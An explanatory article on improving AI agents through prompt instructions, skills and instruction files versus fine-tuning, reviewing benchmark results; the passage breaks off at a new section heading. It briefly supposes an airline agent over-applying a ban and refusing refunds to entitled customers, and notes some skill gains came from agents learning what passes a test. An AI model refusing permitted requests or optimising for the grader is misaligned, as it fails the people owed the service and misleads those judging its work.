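# Prompt instructions versus fine-tuning for improving AI agents, and why extra instructions can hurt reasoning models

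## What are the two ways to change an agent's behaviour?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, calling tools and reading what they return. Companies use agents to serve customers, write and repair software, and carry out tasks that involve many programs. When an agent gets something wrong, its developer can change its behaviour in two ways. Prompting means adding to or rewriting the text the model reads before it acts. Fine-tuning means training the model further, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes next.

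Prompting is quicker and cheaper than fine-tuning, so it is natural to try first, but it does not always work. Telling the model a company rule it could not have known can determine whether it succeeds. Advice on how to reason is much less clearly useful to a model already trained to reason before it acts.

### The agent loop

One example is a support agent for the fictional airline in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents. Customers can cancel any booking within 24 hours of making it, or at any time if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business-class customers can still cancel, but economy customers need travel insurance that covers their reason. The developer puts these rules in the system prompt, the text that comes before the conversation and sets the agent's role.

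A customer asks to cancel an economy booking and get a refund. The agent needs more information to decide, so it asks for the reservation number and the reason, then calls the `get_reservation_details` tool. The record shows an economy booking made three days ago without insurance. The agent checks this against the rules and declines the request. If the customer had been insured and said they were ill, the agent would have listed the planned actions, waited for a clear yes, and called `cancel_reservation`.

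*Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces this cycle of thought, action and observation to ReAct, an early prompting method. A trajectory is the full record of one pass through the cycle, from instructions to final answer.

The airline's software does not enforce the refund rule. According to the policy document, "the API does not check these for the agent", so a call to `cancel_reservation` on the uninsured economy booking would go through. Whether the airline loses the money depends on whether the model applies the rule to the record it has just read.

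### Changing the prompt or changing the weights

Researchers describe an agent as a policy, π_θ(action | prompt, history). This is the probability that a model with weights θ takes a particular action, given its prompt and everything that has happened so far. An action can be a message to the customer or a tool call. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same notation, but combines the system prompt, tool descriptions and past turns into a single state. These probabilities multiply over a run, so an agent with a 98% chance of taking the right action at each of ten steps has only about an 82% chance of getting all ten right.

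Prompting changes the prompt in this expression but not θ. Fine-tuning changes θ. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example outputs, which for an agent are usually good trajectories. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries tasks itself, and training makes it more likely to act as it did in the attempts that scored well. Context distillation combines prompting and fine-tuning by training a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one.

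Prompting requires only someone to write the text and some tasks to test it on. It doesn't require training data, training compute or access to the weights. But the model has to process the prompt again in every conversation, which adds to the running cost. When Yao and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4o as a shop's support agent, the agent cost $0.38 per task. Almost 96% of that was for input, mostly the long system prompt with its policy and tool definitions.

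To fine-tune a model, a developer needs access to its weights or a provider willing to train them. The developer also needs examples. OpenAI accepts as few as ten, but for tool use Hu and colleagues name the need for large, high-quality datasets as the main difficulty. OpenAI also advises developers to set up a reliable test before training. OpenAI's *Model optimization* points out that fine-tuning lets developers use shorter prompts or get a small, cheap model to do a narrow job well.

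According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users, so newcomers to OpenAI's models can change an agent's behaviour only through the prompt. On 6 January 2027, OpenAI will also restrict self-serve creation of training jobs.

A prompt is also easier to undo than fine-tuning. If a new line makes the agent refuse valid refunds, the developer can delete it, and it won't affect the next conversation. Changing the prompt mid-conversation can be harder. Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a developer edits the system prompt and then sends back reasoning that followed the old one, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. A developer who kept the original weights can undo fine-tuning by going back to them, but that discards everything the training taught. Removing a single bad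 habit takes more training. Fine-tuning also ties the work to one base model. OpenAI's fine-tuned models, for example, stop running when the company retires the base model. A developer can move a prompt to the successor model, though it may not work as well there.

### Models that reason before they act

Some models answer a question directly, while others write out intermediate steps first. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers first prompted models for these steps with phrases such as "Let us think step by step", and later trained models to produce them. The major milestones in that shift were OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. Here, a reasoning model means one trained to write out long private working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers or acts.

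According to OpenAI, the trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (the word-pieces that models read and write). These tokens take up room in the model's context, and the developer pays for them but cannot read them. An agent can also reason between tool calls. In the refund case, the trace is where the model would compare the booking record with the fare rules.

The policy notation can show this extra stage:

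π_θ(action | prompt, history) = Σ π_θ(trace | prompt, history) × π_θ(action | prompt, history, trace)

where the sum runs over all the traces the model might write. An added instruction can therefore act twice, once on what the model works out and again on what it does afterwards.

Some models let the developer turn reasoning on or off, a setting known as thinking mode. One example is Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team trained its two flagship models to reason, then added the switch by fine-tuning them on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. The examples without reasoning contained an empty thinking block. To turn thinking off, the developer's software places that empty block at the start of the model's reply, and the model goes straight to the answer. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026)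 reports that the smaller Qwen3 models learned both modes by imitating the flagships.

Nothing else has to change. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compares the exact text that Qwen3 receives in the two modes and finds the same user prompt, with only the empty block and some trailing whitespace added. The weights are the same too, which makes such models useful for isolating what reasoning does. For the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, it did a great deal for mathematics and very little for following instructions or calling tools:

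| Test | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 81.5 | 24.7 |
| BFCL v3 (tool calling) | 70.8 | 68.0 |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 83.4 | 83.2 |

The two columns used slightly different sampling settings, but that hardly accounts for a gap of 57 points in mathematics.

Many of the newest models don't let developers turn reasoning off. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests for no reasoning, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 always use adaptive thinking, and the hosting company Tinfoil lists Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 as always reasoning. Developers instead choose an effort level, which controls how much the model reasons. A clean comparison of the same model with reasoning on and off therefore requires an older or smaller model, and the result may not apply to the strongest ones.

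Developers also decide at least part of what "history" contains. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 dropped the reasoning from earlier turns by default, while GPT-5.6 keeps it. Liu and colleagues found that keeping earlier reasoning raised the scores of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B by roughly 3–5% on multi-turn tool-calling conversations.

### Three kinds of added instruction

"Added instructions" means any text in the prompt, beyond the task itself, that tells the model what to do or how to do it. The term is broad, so it helps to separate three kinds: facts and rules, procedures, and advice on how to think.

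Facts and rules are things the model cannot know without being told. For example, the fictional airline gives some customers a certificate worth $50 per passenger after a delay, if they complain and want to change or cancel the booking. The model could not work out that figure by reasoning. Yao and colleagues measured how much such text helps by deleting the policy document from the system prompt. GPT-4o's score fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the retail tasks, where the rules are close to common sense. The weaker GPT-3.5 lost about one point on the airline tasks (10.8% to 9.6%), apparently because it could not apply the rules even when it had them. So a rule helps most when it is hard to guess and the model is good enough to use it.

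Procedures are the steps for doing the job, such as looking up the booking before discussing a refund, listing the planned action, and waiting for a yes. A capable model can often work out a sensible order from the tool descriptions, but it cannot guess a step that exists only because the company wants it. The model also may not follow a procedure that is written down. Under the retail policy, the agent must collect every item before exchanging any, because the exchange tool works only once per order. In one run, GPT-4o exchanged the first item straight away, so the customer could not exchange the second. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), the agent has to search a collection of documents to find its procedures and even some of its tools.

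Advice on how to think, such as "Think carefully before responding", contains no information about airlines. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, which gives that example, warns that the effect of such lines depends on their exact wording and recommends changing the effort level first. Newer models may not respond to these lines. Claude Fable 5.1 usually followed an instruction to answer without deliberating, but in Anthropic's tests a similar instruction did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

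In practice, one instruction can fit more than one of these types. "Check the fare rules carefully before you cancel" is mainly a procedure, but it also includes some advice. If an experiment adds a page of text that mixes rules, steps and exhortation, its result cannot show which of them caused any change in the agent's behaviour.

### How benchmarks score an agent

τ-bench scores an agent on the outcome of a conversation, because an agent can handle the same refund request in many acceptable ways and comparing its replies word for word with a reference answer is useless. A second language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, a program compares the airline's database with the one correct final state and checks whether the agent gave the customer any information the task called for. The run scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

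This check is fast and leaves little to opinion, but it misses some failures. An agent that cancels the right booking before the user confirms has broken the policy and still passes. For the uninsured economy booking, the correct final state is an unchanged database, so an agent that gives up immediately would also pass.

Five benchmarks, or families of them, come up repeatedly in research on agents:

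| Benchmark | What the agent does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL (Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard) | Calls the right functions, for single requests and over several turns | The calls, or the state they leave behind, match the expected ones |
| τ-bench family | Serves a simulated customer under a written company policy | The final database matches the goal |
| SWE-bench | Repairs a real issue in a GitHub code repository | The project's tests pass |
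| WebShop | Finds and buys a product on a simulated shopping site | The purchase fits the requested features and price |
| AppWorld | Runs errands across simulated everyday apps by writing code | Tests on the apps' final state pass |

The τ-bench family of benchmarks has grown since 2024. The original has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres and Dong (2025) added a telecom domain, which has 114 tasks according to *MUA-RL* (2025). In this domain the customer also has tools, so the agent must talk the customer through a repair. Agents scored significantly lower when they had to do this. *τ-Multilingual* (2026) extends the benchmarks to voice agents in several languages.

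Scores from different papers are often not comparable, even when the benchmark has the same name. *MAD-OPD* (2026) notes that a recent release of τ²-bench corrected more than 75 airline and retail tasks. Scores also depend on the scaffold, the program that runs the loop around the model, so the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists each score under both a model and a scaffold. Its airline test has only 50 tasks, so each is worth two percentage points. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 22% on that test at low reasoning effort and 18% at high, but a difference of two tasks is weak evidence for any theory. Liu and colleagues saw multi-turn BFCL scores move by up to about 3% when they changed only the random seed.

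### Average success and repeated success

Most papers report average success, the share of runs that pass. An airline with thousands of customers asking for much the same thing also needs to know whether the agent gets a given case right every time. Yao and colleagues proposed a measure for this, pass^k: the chance that all of k independent runs of the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. (The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds, which suits a programmer who can test several attempts and keep the best.) If each task gets n runs and c of them pass, the estimate is

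pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n.

If an agent handles every task correctly 90% of the time, its chance of succeeding on a task in all eight independent runs is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Its pass@8, the chance of succeeding in at least one of those runs, is almost 100%.

The 43% figure holds only if every task is equally hard. If the agent instead always handles the same nine bookings in ten correctly and always mishandles the tenth, average success and pass^8 are both 90%. Real agents fall between these two cases. GPT-4o averaged about 61% on the retail tasks, with a pass^8 of just under 25%. If each task had carried the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so the failures must have been concentrated in particular tasks.

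The failures did not always fall on the same tasks, either, or pass^8 would have stayed near 61%. Yao and colleagues had set the agent's sampling randomness to zero but left the simulated customer's on, so much of the variation presumably came from how the customer phrased the request. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends τ-bench partly because its long dialogues let such small differences accumulate. A developer may be able to write a rule for a cluster of similar failures. It is harder to fix an agent with another line in the prompt when it grants one customer a refund and refuses the next because they phrased the request differently, since the prompt may already contain the rule it broke.

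## When do added instructions help an agent?

A few extra lines in a prompt can make a large difference. Liu and colleagues showed this with Qwen3-4B on the multi-turn part of BFCL. They gave the same model four versions of the system prompt:

| System prompt | Average input length (tokens) | Multi-turn score |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL's default | 228 | 22.9% |
| The default, written out twice | 452 | 23.6% |
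| Two added instructions | 302 | 36.0% |
| All four added instructions | 448 | 37.5% |

The added instructions are ordinary working advice. One is to stop calling tools and summarize briefly once the request is complete, say so if no tool is suitable, and ask the user for missing details. Another is to read each tool's description and check that the required fields are present and have the right type. Adding just these two raised the score by 13 points. The full set also includes instructions to break complex requests into steps, never make up parameters, and work out what went wrong before retrying a failed call.

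The duplicated prompt was about as long as the strongest prompt. If a longer input or repeated instructions alone had helped the model, its score should have risen with the duplicated prompt too.

Each score in the table comes from a single run, and changing the random seed alone can move multi-turn scores by about 3 points. The 0.7-point rise from duplication and the 1.5-point gap between two instructions and four could easily be noise. The 13-point rise is far too big to be noise, and the gap remained when scores were averaged over three seeds, with the default prompt at 22.7% and the full set of instructions at 37.2%.

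The stronger prompt also differs from the default in other ways that could affect the result. Under the default prompt, the agent must point out missing parameters but may write only function calls. The stronger prompt drops that restriction. It also changes the call format from a bracketed list to a JSON object inside tags, which may suit Qwen3 better. Liu and colleagues did not test these changes separately, so some of the gain may come from removing a contradictory instruction.

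Qwen3-4B reasoned before its calls in these tests, so a reasoning model can gain from extra instructions. But the benefit depended on the task. On single-turn requests, the full prompt raised the score only from 83.9% to 84.8%, because an agent answering one request has little use for advice on when to stop or how to recover from an error. Liu and colleagues wrote the instructions by hand, and they note that automatic prompt optimisation could have increased the effect.

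### Skills written by experts

Developers also give agents much longer instructions as skills. A skill is a folder containing a document of procedures, sometimes with scripts or reference files. The agent sees the skill's name and a short description, and opens the rest if the skill looks relevant.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help agents on 87 tasks from eight domains. Most of the tasks would take a human specialist one to four hours. The study tested 18 agents, each pairing a model set to high reasoning effort with a scaffold such as Claude Code or Codex. Each agent attempted every task three times with the skills for that task and three times without them, for a total of 9,396 runs, and a test script checked whether each attempt passed.

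Li and colleagues rejected any skill that included the task's filenames, constants or expected outputs, because a skill containing the answer would have invalidated the test. The task instructions never mentioned the skills, so the agents had to find them on their own.

Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. Every configuration improved, but the gains varied widely. With the OpenHands scaffold, GLM 5.1 gained 25.7 points and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained only 4.1. Even GPT-5.5, which had the best score without skills, rose from 51.5% to 67.3%.

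Some agents gained little partly because they often didn't open the skills. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite opened a skill in only 46% of its runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened one in 54% of runs in OpenHands and 90% in Google's Gemini CLI, where its pass rate with skills was 8 points higher. But GPT-5.5 in Codex still failed a third of the time, even though it opened a skill in 99% of its runs.

The gains also varied by domain:

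| Domain | Gain (points) | Without skills | With skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
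| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Li and colleagues think the models had seen less of the specialist procedures in training, so they had more to learn from a document about those procedures. That's plausible, since models get a lot of training on code and mathematics. But nobody measured what these models had seen, and some of the domains have very few tasks.

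Skills take up room in the context, but they can save work. Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenHands took 6.5 minutes per task with skills and 10 without, and its average cost per run fell from $10.99 to $6.37. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's cost in the same scaffold rose from $0.84 to $1.88.

The 16.6-point average is probably higher than most developers should expect. Reviewers removed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and Li and colleagues picked skills from the top quarter for quality, so the figure estimates how much good, well-matched skills help on tasks that call for them. *SkillsBench* also has no equivalent of the duplicated prompt, so some of the gain may have come from having more text in the context, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* reports a smaller gain when the skills came from a search and the researchers then refined them. On Terminal-Bench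 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 57.7% to 65.5%.

### Tasks that got worse

On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with skills than without. The largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, or four runs out of 54. On at least two of the 13 tasks the difference was a single run, so chance could account for much of the decline.

Li and colleagues found some recurring problems in the trajectories from these tasks. Sometimes the skill described a heavier method than the task needed, and the agent never tried a simpler one that would have worked. In other runs, the agent abandoned its own good approach for a generic recipe, or adopted software it couldn't debug.

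In an earlier version of *SkillsBench*, with seven configurations and 84 tasks, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported almost the same average gain, 16.2 points, but the detailed results were quite different. Performance fell on sixteen tasks, by 39.3 points on one of them, and software engineering gained only 4.5 points. The tasks changed between versions as well as the models, so these differences don't show that newer models handle skills better. According to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), the current set shares only 79 tasks with an earlier set of 86, and some of those have new instructions, skills or environments.

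Averaging over 18 configurations can also hide harm, because a skill that helps one agent may hurt another. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 87 SkillsBench tasks with three models in each of three scaffolds. On 32 of the tasks (37%), the same skills helped some of the nine combinations and hurt others. Some of those reversals are presumably noise, but the trajectories showed agents struggling to carry out or adapt the procedures they were given, so a developer can't assume that a skill that works with one model will work with another.

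### Skills written by the model itself

If skills help by supplying something the model lacks, a model should gain little from skills it writes for itself. Li and colleagues tested this with three configurations. An agent wrote skills for a task in one session without solving it, and a fresh agent attempted the task in the next session with only those skills.

The agents did worse than they had with no skills. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code lost 8.1 points, GPT-5.5 in Codex lost 11.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI lost 11.5. Expert-written skills had raised the same three agents' scores by between 18 and 25 points.

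Lack of new knowledge can't be the whole explanation, since a document that adds nothing should leave the score where it was. Part of the loss came from the set-up. In Claude Code the writing and the solving shared a single run, and on one task the writing used up the run before the agent produced an answer. Agents also trusted mistakes in their skills. One skill gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres, and both agents that used it submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. (That example is weaker than it looks, because a later version of the test accepts millimetres.)

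Li and colleagues inspected 12 trajectories from Codex and Gemini CLI and found no sign in 10 of them that the agent had looked at the skills. Unread skills are unlikely to lower a score, so the cause of the drop in those two configurations is unclear. The earlier version used a simpler method: the agent wrote down useful procedures and then solved the task. Scores fell by only 1.3 points on average, which is closer to what we would expect if the model was writing down what it already knew.

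### Short skills and long ones

In *SkillsBench*, agents generally gained more on tasks with shorter skill documents. Li and colleagues sorted the tasks into four groups by the total length of their skill documents. Agents gained 19.0 points on the tasks with the shortest documents, 21.5 on the next group, 14.5 on the third and 0.7 on the tasks with the longest. They gained 18 or 19 points on tasks with up to three skills and 10.1 on tasks with four or more.

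This is weaker evidence for brevity than it seems. The groups contain different tasks, and the longest-document group has only five. A task may have a long manual because it is complicated, and the agent might then have failed with a short one too. The pattern also changed between versions. In the earlier one, the second-longest group gained the most (18.8 points), and only the poor result for the longest documents, a loss of 2.9 points, appeared in both.

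A better test keeps the task fixed and rewrites the skill, as *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) does for 30 SkillsBench tasks and two models. Both models did better with a skill than without one, while the differences between ways of presenting it were smaller and less stable. So a developer should probably make sure the skill contains what the agent needs before worrying about its length.

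### A planning prompt for machine-learning competitions

The skills in *SkillsBench* mostly explain how to do a particular job. In *TraceML*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried something more general. They compared an agent's working habits with those of skilled people, then wrote the missing habits into a prompt.

One study compared people and agents on seven competitions from Kaggle, a site where entrants build models to make predictions from a dataset. The agent was Codex, running GPT-5.4 mini for up to 12 hours. Both people and agents combined the predictions of several models, a technique called ensembling. Codex spent most of its ensembling effort adjusting how much weight to give models it already had, while the best human competitors more often added new ones.

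The planning prompt was about 1,000 tokens long. It banned some habits, such as repeatedly making the same kind of small adjustment or checking a model on a single held-out portion of the data. Its recommendations included building an ensemble early and using K-fold validation, which splits the data into several parts and tests on each in turn. It also contained tips for different types of data and a checklist, which the agent received again every 30 minutes.

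Five of the seven competitions improved, and none got clearly worse. The final column gives the results when Yan and colleagues kept the half-hourly interruptions but took out the planning advice:

| Competition | Better score | Standard prompt | Planning prompt | Reminders without advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| amex | Higher | 0.023 | 0.781 | 0.022 |
| ranzcr | Higher | 0.545 | 0.877 | 0.583 |
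| hms | Lower | 1.050 | 0.718 | 1.377 |
| gquest | Higher | 0.371 | 0.429 | 0.388 |
| aes2 | Higher | 0.771 | 0.817 and 0.808 | 0.796 |
| commonlit | Lower | 0.510 | 0.505 and 0.517 | 0.512 |
| equity | Higher | 0.675 | 0.670 and 0.680 | 0.670 |

The two largest improvements started from near failure. With the standard prompt, the agent's ranzcr score was close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing, and its amex score was almost zero. The agent failed in much the same way when given only the reminders, so the improvements probably came from the planning advice and not from unlucky standard-prompt runs.

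The evidence for the more ordinary gains is weaker. Yan and colleagues had at most two runs per condition and estimated the noise, about 0.01, from two pairs of repeated runs. Their scores show reminders without advice beating the standard prompt on ranzcr, gquest and aes2, although they write that this never happened. The full planning prompt did better still on all three, but on aes2 the reminders alone produced more than half of its gain. Either the interruptions helped a little or the noise was larger than Yan and colleagues thought.

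### What the planning prompt could not change

Yan and colleagues also found that the agent adjusted ensemble weights about a fifth as often as before. It began making small edits early in the run, which it had almost never done, and made more of them than the best human competitors did.

The bans had a cruder effect. After the prompt ruled out single held-out tests, the agent stopped using them entirely, although about a quarter of the versions of top competitors' code still included one. Yan and colleagues argue that a ban gives the agent a direction but not a point at which to stop. It isn't clear that this hurt the agent, since the scores rose anyway, but the same effect could matter a lot elsewhere. If an airline tells its agent not to give refunds too easily, the agent might stop giving them even to customers who are entitled to one.

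Other instructions had no effect because the agent already complied. Without being told, Codex averaged predictions across K-fold splits and saved the predictions it would need later at least as often as the best people did. A developer could have found this out beforehand by reading some trajectories.

It is harder to explain why the planning prompt made Codex switch less often between kinds of work, such as preparing data and training models. Human competitors switched on 13–14% of their steps, while Codex switched on about 7% without the prompt and 2.2% with it. Yan and colleagues count this among the behaviours that the prompt doesn't directly name, but one line tells the agent to "cycle through" validation, features, models and ensembles, and the checklist includes checking whether it has been stuck on one type of task. An instruction to keep a certain rhythm over 12 hours seems much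 harder to follow than an instruction to use a particular technique, which the agent can satisfy once.

### What the useful instructions had in common

The successful instructions mostly gave the agent something it lacked: information, a clear idea of what the output should look like, or a procedure it wasn't already using. The tasks with the biggest gains in *SkillsBench* show this clearly.

In one task, the agent must use river records to identify which measuring stations face a flood risk. Agents without the skill tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill specified the US Geological Survey's standard distribution and the function calls needed to fit it, and the pass rate rose to 68.5%. The models could surely have done the calculation without the skill, but they either hadn't learned the required method or failed to retrieve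 it.

Another task is to compare hedge funds' holdings using their filings to the US financial regulator. No agent passed without the skill, which explained where to find the filings and how they are laid out. With it, agents passed 68.5% of the time. In a third case, agents could load the data for a spreadsheet but rarely produced a working pivot table. Step-by-step guidance for the right software library raised their pass rate from 1.9% to 40.7%.

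Li and colleagues examined the skills for the ten tasks with the largest gains, which averaged 67 points. They found working scripts with sensible default settings, the names of the right data sources, and warnings about oddities in the data. Some skills also specified the exact file format or mathematical property that the test script checked. A developer usually knows what form the output must take, so it's reasonable to tell the agent. But some of these gains therefore came from agents learning what would pass the test, rather than getting better at the underlying work.

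A skill can be on the right topic and still leave out the step where the agent gets stuck. Cheng and colleagues broke tasks into basic operations and ranked publicly available skills by how many of the required operations they supported, rather than by how relevant they looked. Choosing the top skill by this ranking raised pass rates by 4 to 6 points. The comparison covered only 23 tasks, so the gain is about one more task solved, and the idea is sensible but barely tested.

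The same instruction can add a necessary step to some tasks and an unnecessary one to others. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) describes a rule used in GPT-5.1's runs on AppWorld, which required the agent to check that the names in a note matched the user's contacts before requesting money. On tasks about splitting shared expenses, where names were ambiguous, the rule had an estimated effect of +0.50. On single-app tasks, it made the agent check irrelevant contacts, and the estimated effect was −0.67. The average effect over all tasks was −0.03, so a developer who looked only at the overall score would have concluded that the rule did nothing.

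## When do more instructions stop helping?

Coding agents are a good test of when added instructions stop helping, because many of them read a page or more of standing instructions before every task. Developers keep these in a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which usually describes the repository's layout, how to build and test the code, and the team's conventions. More than 60,000 public repositories include such a file, and the makers of coding agents recommend using one.

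### Do instruction files help coding agents?

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested these files in two settings. The first used 300 SWE-bench tasks from 11 popular Python repositories. None of the repositories had an instruction file, so each agent wrote one with its maker's recommended command. The second used 138 new tasks from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had written their own files. On these tasks, the agents worked with the developers' file, a generated file or no file. An attempt succeeded if its code passed the tests.

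| Agent | SWE-bench, no file | SWE-bench, generated file | New tasks, no file | New tasks, generated file | New tasks, developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9% | 58.7% | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 54.4% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7% | 47.6% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1% | 32.4% | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

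Neither kind of file made a significant difference compared with no file. Generated files lowered success by an average of half a point on SWE-bench and 2 points on the new tasks, while developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. Each agent attempted each task only once, and the standard errors on the new tasks are about 4 points, so the study could easily have missed a small gain or loss. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) cites the study as finding that the files tend to reduce success, but the study's current version shows no reliable effect.

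The effect on cost is much clearer. Generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on the new tasks, and developers' files raised it by about 19%. GPT-5.2's cost rose the most, from $0.38 to $0.57 per new task with a generated file.

### Agents followed the files

The agents acted on what they read. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with less than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. With a file, agents also ran more tests and searched and read more code, and the two GPT models reasoned for longer, all of which costs money. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the testing advice from the generated files, GPT-5.2's cost on the new tasks fell from $0.47 to $0.37, with no significant change in success.

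Much of the text in the files covered things agents could easily find out themselves. Nearly all the files that Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 generated contained an overview of the repository, but agents with a file were no quicker to reach the code that needed changing. GPT-5.1 mini was slower because it searched for the instruction file and reread it, sometimes more than once, although the text was already in its context.

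To test whether redundancy was the problem, Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the repositories' other documentation and reran the agents, leaving out Claude Code because of the expense. This time the generated files raised success by 2.7 points on average and did better than the developers' files. A file that adds nothing in a well-documented repository can therefore still be useful in a poorly documented one.

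The tests check only whether the code works. If a team wants its agent to use uv, a line saying so may be worth having even though the agent would have passed the tests without it. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to requirements that the repository doesn't already document.

### A smaller test with newer models

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a similar experiment, run in July 2026. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks, and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted the same 15 and two more. Each agent tried each task nine times: three with no file, three with the repository's AGENTS.md in its prompt, and three with wiki pages it could consult. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a file and 55.6% with either the file or the wiki. Codex passed 58.8% without a file, 56.9% with the file and 52.9% with the wiki.

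Khatri puts the effect at less than 10 points in either direction for Claude Code and less than 15 for Codex. These limits are less certain than they appear, because on most tasks the agent either always passed or always failed regardless of what it had read, which makes the conditions look alike. In Khatri's own simulation, an experiment with 17 tasks would detect a true effect of 30 points only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks. The experiment is some evidence against a very large effect, but it could have missed a 5-point gain from a team's file.

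Khatri looked at runs that had failed only a few tests and found mistakes that an instruction file probably would not have prevented. In one, the agent implemented an entire compiler optimisation but introduced a bug. In another, the agent was asked to renew a login token before it expired, but wrote code that renewed it only after a request had failed. Khatri reran two of these near misses with and without the instructions, and adding the instructions did not turn either failure into a pass.

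One line did change how Claude Code worked. The instruction file for opshin, a compiler, warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average attempt took 2,066 seconds instead of 2,689. Khatri found this pattern after the fact and in only five tasks, so it may not hold up. But a test suite's running time is the sort of information that belongs in an instruction file, since an agent can otherwise learn it only by running the suite.

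### How rules add up

Even when every rule is useful, an agent is less likely to follow all of them as their number grows. Suppose that N rules apply to a task and the agent follows each one with probability p, independently of the others. As with the steps of a run, the probabilities multiply, so the agent follows every rule with probability p^N. If p is 0.98, that is 82% for 10 rules, 45% for 40 and 4% for 160.

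N counts only the rules that apply. An airline's policy might contain 80 rules, but only a handful apply when a customer cancels one economy booking.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays that followed 10 to 160 rules at once, and used a program to check every rule. Five rules appeared every time: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a required first word, a required closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words.

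The table shows the share of essays that followed every rule. The figures in brackets are the shares p^N predicts if each model still follows individual rules at the rate implied by its 10-rule score.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% (88%) | 24% (77%) | 0% (60%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% (84%) | 31% (71%) | 2% (51%) |
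| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% (72%) | 12% (52%) | 0% (27%) |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% (53%) | 10% (28%) | 0% (8%) |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% (35%) | 9% (12%) | 1% (1%) |

Only Qwen 27B, which had the lowest score at 10 rules, stayed close to the prediction. The other models' scores fell much faster. Sonnet 5's results imply that it followed each rule about 99.4% of the time with 10 rules and 96.5% with 40. That drop is larger than it looks, because the added rules were mostly easier than the original five and should have raised the average.

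When given 120 or 160 rules, no model wrote an essay that followed all of them. Breaking one rule counted as a failure, so a failed essay could still have followed 119 of 120 rules. When the rules were in prose or a table, Gemini often returned a fragment of its own rule-checking instead of an essay.

Rewriting the rules as bullet points, plain lines, prose or a table did not prevent the collapse. Moving them from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to Sonnet 5. The models wrote single essays without tools, so the results don't predict how an agent would perform, but they are a reason not to test rules one at a time.

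### Where the calculation goes wrong

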